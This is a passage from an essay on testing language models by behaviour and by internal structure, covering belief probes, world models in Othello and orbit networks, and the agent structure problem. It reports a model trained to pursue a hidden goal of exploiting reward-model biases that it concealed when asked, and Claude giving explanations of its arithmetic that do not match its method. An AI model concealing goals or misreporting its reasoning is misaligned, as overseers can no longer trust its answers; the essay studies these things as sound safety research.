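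This helps explain why other researchers had found the network's world model fragile, especially when two different boards allow the same next moves. The network represents the board, but most accurately the parts it uses to predict the next move. Its accuracy at predicting legal moves would not, on its own, have given any reason to expect this weakness.

In another experiment, they trained small models on children's stories while blocking pre-caching. The average loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal training, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 8% to about 4%. But probes could identify parts of speech about equally well in both kinds of model, so pre-caching seems to matter for something more complex than basic grammar.

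Their results are also a reason not to infer planning too readily. In Google's Gemma 2, they looked for features that help predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features that mainly affected later predictions were less useful for predicting those tokens than features that mainly affected the next prediction. Much apparent look-ahead may therefore exist because nearby tokens depend on similar information. For example, knowing that a text is a recipe helps to predict both the next word and the fifth word after it.

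Being able to predict later words from a model's internal state is therefore weak evidence that the model has planned them. The rhyme experiment is stronger evidence, because changing the planned word also changed the words before it.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the study of line breaks that Alexander uses as an example, deals with a case where the model needs to predict only the next token. Claude 3.5 Haiku receives tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. To predict a break in text of a fixed width, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens on the current line and compare the total with the width. It represents these quantities along curves, with features that each respond to a particular range of positions, much as *place cells* in an animal's brain respond to particular places. Attention heads rotate the curves to make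 the comparison.

Understanding this mechanism let Gurnee and colleagues find "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the count. This is a good example of how structure-based tests can help, since few people testing line breaks through behaviour alone would have had a reason to try those sequences.

### Four criteria for a belief

A character count has a clear role, so researchers know what to look for, but beliefs are harder to identify. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief to be called one. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

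*Accuracy* requires that the beliefs a probe reads from a model be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the facts. If true beliefs don't help explain a model's success, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. Testers have to use settled questions, such as whether Paris is in France, rather than disputed ones, such as whether people have free will.

*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with one another. A high credence in "The cup is to the right of the dog" should come with a high credence in "The dog is to the left of the cup" and a low credence in the negation. The same probe should work on combinations of sentences joined by "and" or "or".

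*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work for cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model might track truth in a different way for every subject, but then nobody could use a probe trained on cities to find out what the model believes about medicine.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as it would rely on a belief. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model with accurate beliefs recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

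None of the criteria is enough alone. A probe may be accurate because it tracks "true and easy to check online" rather than truth, if the two match on every sentence in the test set. A representation of "true in the world of this novel" can be perfectly coherent without tracking what is actually true. Use is difficult to test because a belief can lead to almost any action, depending on what else the system believes and wants. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would write different things.

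Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, probing both the main internal state and individual attention heads of several models.

| Criterion | What it rules out | Mendozza and Søgaard's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A representation unrelated to the facts | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Readings that change with the wording | Moderate |
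| Uniformity | A separate code for each subject | Consistent across subjects when the probe's training data was varied |
| Use | Information that the model ignores | Steering reliably changed what the models did |

The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some philosophical accounts, including *minimal functionalism*, which identifies a belief by a small set of roles it plays.

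*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) distinguishes what a model treats as true from what is true. Models tended to keep answers that their internal states represented as correct and retract those represented as incorrect, even when the representation was wrong. Steering a model towards treating its answer as correct made retraction less likely, and steering it the other way made retraction much more likely. In the second case, the model also tended to add information about the answer, such as a person's place of birth, as if to check it. One representation thus affected several aspects of behaviour, as we would expect of a belief.

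In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system trained only to predict tokens may still need beliefs. They give the example of an investor who cares only about profit but needs beliefs about companies, because true ones make money. Hofweber and colleagues would accept that true representations can be useful to a predictor but deny that this makes them beliefs. The four criteria don't settle that dispute, since they concern what a representation does rather than what it is supposed to do. Meeting them doesn't establish agency either, because agency also requires aims.

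### What a goal would look like inside

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives a structural account that adds detail to the mechanistic sense of "goal" described earlier. On this account, a goal-directed system should have a fairly compact representation of what it pursues, separable from the process that pursues it. That process should work in a wide range of environments, and describing the system this way should help to predict what else is inside it. The system doesn't have to plan far ahead. One whose goal concerns only the next minute can be just as goal-directed as one whose goal concerns the next century, though it may be less dangerous.

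Suppose two programs always find the exit of a maze. One searches through routes, while the other relies on good rules of thumb, such as "at a junction, turn towards the lower right". If we change the stored location of the exit, the first program should head for the new location. The second has no stored location to change, and it may move away from the exit in a maze where the exit is at the upper left.

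The rhyme experiment meets part of this description. "Rabbit" is a compact representation of a target, and when the researchers replaced it with "green", the model wrote a line leading to that word instead. But the target came from the prompt's rhyme requirement and mattered for only one line. To show that a model has a lasting goal of its own, researchers would need to find a representation that persists across prompts and show that changing it redirects the model's plans in many situations.

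Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' steering experiment changed the strength of competing answers, which is closer to changing a belief than to changing a goal. In Leela, the look-ahead could be part of a process that pursues winning, but finding the look-ahead isn't the same as finding a separate representation of winning. The post also leaves open whether a large enough collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals. If one could, a system might act like a determined agent in almost every situation without containing anything that fits the structural account.

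### Objections to evidence from inside a model

Hase calls interpreting features "an art" that is "hardly a science". Researchers typically look at the five or ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and decide what those texts have in common. Ten texts usually have many things in common, and people tend to notice the ones they expect. A full check would require running the model over all its training text, and would still show only a correlation.

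Software that labels features has the same problem. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, researchers at T-Tech looked for the line-break mechanism in openly available models. They found features that closely tracked position in a line, but the automatic labels often left out their role in counting.

Interventions partly answer this objection, because a wrong label should lead to wrong predictions. If the "rabbit" feature represented "animals in poems", inserting it should have produced hares and foxes too. It did produce one hare, in a line the researchers counted as a success, so the label may be slightly too narrow. Researchers can also test their methods on networks they have built to work in a known way, as Sun and Toneva did.

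Results can also depend on the examples that researchers choose. To find out how a vision model represents stripes, they can train a probe to find a direction that separates pictures with stripes from pictures without them. Hase notes that a different set of pictures may give a different direction, which makes it hard to say that either one is *the* representation of stripes.

The best-documented failure concerns probes for truth. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about five subjects, such as cities and animals, and found that the probes did well on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B with similar results, but when they added "not" to some of the sentences, five of six probes did worse than chance. A probe that ignored the "not" would get every such sentence wrong, so the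 probes had evidently learned something other than truth. Even after further training that included negated sentences, accuracy on common facts was only 40–60%, down from over 80%.

They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a sentence $s$ and its negation, by minimising

$$\big[p(s)-(1-p(\neg s))\big]^2+\min\{p(s),p(\neg s)\}^2.$$

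The first term of the loss is lowest when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second falls as the probe becomes more confident. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme probabilities however uncertain the model is. A probe that answers 0 for every sentence with "not" and 1 for all others gets a loss of zero, whether or not the sentences are true. Some of the probes had learned roughly this rule, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%.

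These results show that the particular probes fail, and they are good reason to distrust any lie detector tested on only one kind of sentence. They don't show that models lack a representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of the network, whereas a commenter on their post reported that the best layer in a 70-billion-weight Llama model was the 22nd of 80. Mendozza and Søgaard's more consistent results with varied data also suggest that better training helps. But no set of sentences can rule out every other property that correlates with truth, because researchers can label only sentences whose truth they already know.

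Even an accurate probe wouldn't be a lie detector, because lying requires an intention as well as a belief, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked at cases where a probe and a model's answer disagree, which some researchers had taken as evidence of lying. Often the probe was better calibrated on uncertain questions. If a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.45 and the probe gives it 0.55, the probe is right and the model is wrong, but the model hasn't lied.

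Finally, researchers may find only the concepts they look for, as the Othello experiments show. Li and colleagues' linear probes did badly when they looked for black and white discs, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, looked instead for discs belonging to the player about to move and discs belonging to the opponent. Linear probes could then read the board well. The network had stored the board in a simple form, though not the one people would use in a diagram.

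Methods that search for features without a concept in mind reduce this danger, but someone still has to interpret the features. Hase proposes judging methods by what they help people do, such as correcting a specific mistake in a model without retraining it. An interpretation that repeatedly lets engineers fix the mistakes they intend to fix is probably close to the truth, even if it uses human concepts.

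That standard still depends on behaviour, because engineers can tell that they have fixed a mistake only by looking at what the model does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues more broadly that before researchers can call an internal state a belief or an intention, they need to list what such states normally do and check that this one does it. In the Othello, rhyme and retraction experiments, the evidence that a network used a representation was a change in its output.

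## When the two kinds of test disagree, and how to combine them

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted the planets' positions very well, but it didn't explain the ellipses or help with other problems. Newton's law of gravity later did both. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a next-token predictor trained on orbits would also progress from predicting them to learning the law of gravity.

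### Good orbits without the law of gravity

They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals as tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

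The researchers then adapted the network to a related problem. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

so doubling the distance $r$ cuts the force to a quarter. They fine-tuned the network to output the force in our own solar system, giving it the right answer for 1% of the positions, and it did badly on the rest. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the five left out distance altogether. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

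Vafa and colleagues used a more demanding behavioural test, although the result looks like a failed structural one. They never examined the network's internal states, because they thought that the insides of large models were too hard to interpret and that a probe might find information the network doesn't use. Instead, they measured how a network extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. If it has learned the right underlying state, it should give the same answer to inputs that share a state and usually different answers to inputs that don't. Both conditions matter, since a network that always answered "1" would meet the first perfectly.

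The researchers also applied this test to networks trained on Othello. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so training on Othello had not improved either score. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves.

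Li and colleagues found a representation of the Othello board inside a network and showed that changing it changed the network's moves. That result is compatible with a failure to adapt, because a network may use the board to choose legal moves without relying on it when learning something new from a hundred examples. Failure to adapt is therefore good evidence about how useful the network will be for new tasks, but weaker evidence that it lacks the information.

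*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to its tokens. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 tokens, and the network had to learn that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit formed four clumps in its internal map, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

They trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions a network could use. Networks that used 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Networks that used only two positions represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The networks that used 100 positions, which had learned Kepler's description rather than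 Newton's, made better predictions because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. They suspect that a network of the Newtonian kind would cope better with situations unlike its training data, though they didn't test this. There is also a simpler reason why the force appears. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet with acceleration $a$ moves according to

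$$r_{i+1}\approx 2r_i-r_{i-1}+a\,\Delta t^2.$$

A network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two must therefore encode the acceleration in some form, even if it hasn't learned that gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

### Adding one way and describing another

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 by using two routes at once, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). One route estimates that the total is near 92. The other works out that the total ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. As long as the estimate is off by less than five, 95 is the only answer that fits both.

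When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The answer is correct and the explanation describes a valid method, but it is not the method the network used. Claude learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written. It had to learn to add without such examples, and nothing in its training made its explanations match how it adds.

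A system's account of itself is therefore another output that needs checking. Some accounts are accurate. When Claude wrote out its steps for finding the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found that features for the square root of 64 were active. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. This second result is less certain, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. On AXRP, Hase says one of the field's main lessons is that models can give convincing explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. Such an explanation can still suggest what to test. If a model's explanation for a sum is that it carried a 1, researchers can look for an internal state that represents the carried 1 and check whether changing it changes the sum.

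An unfamiliar method can still be a good one. Anthropic's researchers found that a model's component for "6 plus 9 ends in 5" also helps to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, since 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When they replaced that component with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes another strange but general method, in Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents a number by its remainders, each as a position on a circle. For example, 17 is at position 1 on a circle of two, 2 on a circle of five and 7 on a circle of ten. The model adds the remainders separately, and it uses the same component for sums, days of the week and months. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Goodfire changed the month in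 the answer by changing the component's result, but had to make the circles many times larger than normal to do so. Both models would have failed a structural test that looked only for the school method, even though each has a method that works well beyond written sums.

### Four combinations of results

With two kinds of test there are four possible combinations of results.

| Behaviour | Structure | Example | Reasonable conclusion |
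|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | An Othello network that uses an internal board to find legal moves | Expect success in similar cases, and test how far it extends |
| Pass | Fail | A program that looks up every sum to 100 | Rely on it only for the kinds of case already tested |
| Fail | Pass | A chess network that finds the winning move and then plays another | The ability is there, so find out what prevents its use |
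| Fail | Fail | An Othello network before training | There is no reason to credit it with the ability, unless both tests were poor |

The second combination matters most for safety. Anthropic mentions a version of Claude that researchers trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that scored its answers. It tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found internal features that represented those biases. Someone who saw only its answers might have concluded that it had no such goal.

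People more often overlook the third combination, in which a system has an accurate model of its surroundings but still does badly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this can happen because the system plans badly. A system can also fail a behavioural test because of the set-up, which was the reason for GPT-6 Astra's lower score on the ARC games.

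Two results disagree only if the tests were about the same thing. The orbit networks with a long memory fail a test for Newton's forces and pass one for Kepler's ellipses, but these results don't conflict because the tests look for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. The term can mean a representation of the present position, like the board inside an Othello network, or, as Richens and colleagues use it, something that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The same network could pass under one definition and fail under the other.

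### Whether success requires the parts of an agent

If only systems with a certain structure could succeed reliably, a behavioural test would also test for that structure. Researchers call the agency version of this idea the *agent structure problem*. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes it as a conjecture, which nobody has yet made precise, that a system that behaves like an agent probably has an agent's structure.

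*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a 2024 post by the same research group, proposes that the structure has three parts: a world model that changes with new observations, a planning module that picks out possible actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that determines which result the system prefers. A system behaves like an agent if it steers events towards some outcome in a wide range of environments.

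The range of environments has to be wide because simple rules can succeed in a narrow one. In a maze without loops, anyone who keeps to the left-hand wall will reach the exit without a map or a plan. Even across varied environments, a table listing the best action after every possible series of observations would do as well as any agent. The post suggests excluding such tables by limiting the length of the system's description. Such a table would be enormous, like the list in Block's look-up machine, so a short program that does equally well must calculate its actions. But if the limit is too strict, it will exclude every successful system.

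The group hopes to prove a theorem for the minimum amount of agent structure a system could have, given its length, how long it ran and how well it did. In 2024 they had neither proved such a theorem nor stated it exactly.

If the conjecture is true, observers could tell from behaviour alone roughly how much of an agent a system is. If it is false, there could be systems that succeed reliably in many environments without being built like agents. Dovetail argues that such systems would be less dangerous, and that knowing how to build them would reduce the pressure to build risky ones. The first claim seems too hasty, because a system that reliably steers events towards a harmful outcome is dangerous whatever is inside it. However, a system without a planner might be less able to find new ways round people who try to stop it.

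There is a proof for something related to one of the three parts. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions in an environment with a finite number of states. It can always see which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action leads to a given state never changes. The agent doesn't act at random. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who sees which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out the environment's probabilities. For an event with probability $P$, the error is at most

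$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two ways to succeed. Suppose turning a handle opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can press a red button and succeed if the door opens at most $k$ times in 50 attempts, or press a blue button and succeed if it opens more than $k$ times. A good agent presses whichever button gives it the better chance. If it switches from blue to red when $k$ reaches about 15, the door must open roughly 30% of the time. This goal has 101 steps, so for an agent with $\delta=0.1$ the estimate is off by at most 0.07. With goals a hundred times as long, it would be off by at most 0.007.

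Richens and colleagues also show that long goals are essential, by proving that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action even when nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average.

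Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything, sometimes choose at random, or can achieve far fewer goals. For agents that choose at random, $\delta$ must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always have a 50% chance of success, which is at least half of the best possible chance, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

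These theorems show that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, but they do not solve the agent structure problem. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the result doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. A gigantic table with the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, because an observer could work out the door's probability from the table. The theorems also don't cover planning or values. Their main assumption, near-best performance on every goal of a certain kind, is much stronger than anything a benchmark shows about a language model.

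### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

Training does not close this gap, because a loss or a reward depends on what a network outputs. Two networks with the same outputs on the training data get the same score, even if they produce those outputs in very different ways. Vafa and colleagues connect this to the known statistical problem that many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

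Suppose an assistant gives helpful answers throughout training. It may aim to help its users, aim for high ratings, or have a large collection of habits and no general aim. If all three would have produced the same answers, those answers aren't evidence for one over another. Training can still favour one indirectly, for instance because gradient descent finds it sooner or it needs fewer weights, but observing more of the same behaviour won't reveal which.

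Tests can distinguish between mechanisms only where their behaviour or internal states differ. A question whose honest answer would get a low rating distinguishes a mechanism that produces honest answers from one that produces highly rated answers. An unusual request might reveal a collection of habits. But if developers then train on those cases, the mechanisms that survive will again give the same results on everything that has been tested.

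### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much each test should count. Suppose a network adds numbers, and we want to know whether it has a general method or a patchwork of rules for particular cases. We start out thinking that the two are equally likely. A network with a general method would pass our behavioural test 90% of the time and a patchwork would pass 60% of the time, so a pass favours the general method by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The chances of passing a structural test are 70% and 10%, so a pass there favours it by 7. These numbers are invented, but a patchwork probably would find it easier to get the right answers than to have the right internal states. If the tests are independent, the odds after two passes are

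$$1\times1.5\times7=10.5.$$

After both tests, the general method is about 91% likely, compared with 60% after the behavioural test alone and 87.5% after the structural test alone. The same numbers give the probability for each of the four combinations of test results.

| Behaviour | Structure | Odds for a general method | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 10.5 to 1 | 91% |
| Pass | Fail | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
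| Fail | Pass | 1.75 to 1 | 64% |
| Fail | Fail | 0.08 to 1 | 8% |

The tests are often not independent. Researchers tend to use the same examples for both, so if neither test includes a sum above 100, both can miss a method that fails at 101. Also, a patchwork good enough to pass one test may be more likely than other patchworks to pass the second. In the extreme case, every network that passes the structural test would also have passed the behavioural one. The chance of passing both is then the chance of passing the structural test, which is 70% for a general method and 10% for a patchwork. The odds are 7 to 1, the same as with the structural test alone.

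Interventions make the overlap worse, because researchers judge them by the system's outputs. Richens and colleagues warn that this reasoning can be circular. If a representation counts as a world model only when the system acts sensibly after researchers change that representation, the test already assumes much of what it is supposed to establish. One remedy is to use the structural finding to predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. The study of line breaks did this by using the counting mechanism to find character sequences that disrupt the count.

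### Whether one kind of test should come first

On AXRP, Hase calls the two approaches "totally complementary" because they describe a model at different levels. The low level covers the components that produce the next token, and the high level covers beliefs and desires. When Llama does arithmetic with months, knowing that "it adds six to eight" is enough to predict its answer, but someone who wanted to correct a wrong answer might need to know about the circles.

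Hase warns that researchers who work only at the low level may never understand large models fast enough to keep up with their abilities, while those who work only at the high level may treat models as more human and more rational than they are. Hase therefore wants high-level descriptions, but only ones that researchers have checked against what happens inside the model.

Some AI safety researchers think structural tests should take priority. They argue that a model trained on nearly everything people have written could make a discovery by combining a result in physics with one in biology, because no person knew both. From outside, this might look the same as inventing a new idea. They fear that a system would already be dangerous by the time its behaviour clearly showed the difference, so they want tools that can detect general reasoning earlier.

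A possible behavioural reply is to remove an entire scientific field from the training text and see whether the model can reinvent it. The difficulty is deciding how much to remove. If too little is removed, the model may be able to pass by combining known ideas, and if too much is removed, most people would fail the test too.

The case for putting behaviour first is that a system affects the world only through what it does. This argument is decisive when people can check the output directly. A computer has checked every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so we can know the proof is correct without knowing how Claude found its part. The argument is less convincing when the worry is about a rare situation that testers can't produce. Some dangerous conditions are easier to describe by the system's internal states than by the inputs that would cause them, and researchers could set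 those states directly and see what the system does.
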